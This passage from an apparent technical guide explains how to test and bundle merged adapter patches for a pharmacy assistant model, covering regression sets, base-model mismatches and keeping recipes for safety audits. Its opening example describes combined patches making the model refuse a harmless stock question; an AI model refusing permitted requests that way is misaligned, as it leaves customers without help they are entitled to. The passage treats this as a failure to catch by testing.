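Testing the patches only in pairs isn't enough. Suppose the model refuses a request when the push toward refusal reaches 1, and each of three patches adds 0.4 to that push when a user asks a harmless question about which tablets are in stock. Any two patches add 0.8, so every pair passes the test, but all three add 1.2 and the model refuses to answer.

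Supporting a few fixed combinations and testing each one completely is more practical. The pharmacy could release its patches in numbered bundles, each adding one patch to the last, which would mean testing 20 bundles over the life of the product. If a new bundle fails, customers can return to the previous one. A few customers may need exceptions, such as a clinic where the model is allowed to discuss doses, and each exception adds another bundle to test.

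Before building a bundle, the developer should test every patch alone on the exact model it will modify. Otherwise, a weak patch is hard to distinguish from one that merging has damaged. Aharon and colleagues checked 80 randomly chosen public adapters and found that only 7.5 percent matched their declared base model and changed it by a meaningful amount. In one of their merges, an adapter made for Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 raised the loss on GSM8K from 9 to 22 points. The developer should therefore retest every patch whenever the underlying model is updated, even if the files still load without an error.

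Each patch also needs a regression set, a permanent collection of test requests that the developer runs on every later bundle. It should include familiar and unfamiliar wordings of in-scope requests, near misses such as the stock question, and requests that involve other rules. As calculated earlier, each of 20 independent rules must hold about 99.7 percent of the time for all 20 to hold 95 percent of the time. To support a failure rate below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, a rule has to pass about 1,000 representative test requests without a failure, far more than twenty short demonstrations would provide.

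The bundle also needs tests of general ability, since a merge can preserve every rule and still make the model worse at programming. If the developer adjusts the patches' weights, the examples used to choose the weights should be separate from those used for the final test. Aharon and colleagues used 250 problems to choose settings and a different 1,319 to report results.

*Compress then Merge* (2026), which proposes a way to compress several adapters into one, warns that merging makes it difficult to link a behavior to the adapter or data it came from, which complicates safety audits. The developer should keep the original patches, their training data and the recipe for each bundle. The developer can remove a patch from a plain sum by subtracting it, but has to rebuild a TIES bundle without it. A patch trained on top of another, as in the stacking experiment by Arif and colleagues, may also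 stop working properly when the earlier patch is removed.

When two patches conflict, the best-supported remedy is to train one adapter on the examples for both. For this the developer needs a replay set for every patch, kept apart from the regression set so that the tests stay valid. The business-rule experiments suggest that many rules can coexist when a model learns them together, although it isn't known whether those updates were low-rank. (Compliance2LoRA offers another option, because it generates one adapter for whichever policies are switched on instead of merging stored patches.)

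The pharmacy could therefore use a separate patch for an urgent fix, then include the fix in a jointly trained adapter at the next scheduled release. If the privacy patch makes the model withhold delivery dates from customers who have passed the identity check, the joint training data should include return requests that involve the identity check, the delivery date and the 30-day limit together. The pharmacy can keep the old patches available for customers who haven't yet upgraded, but only in bundles it has tested.
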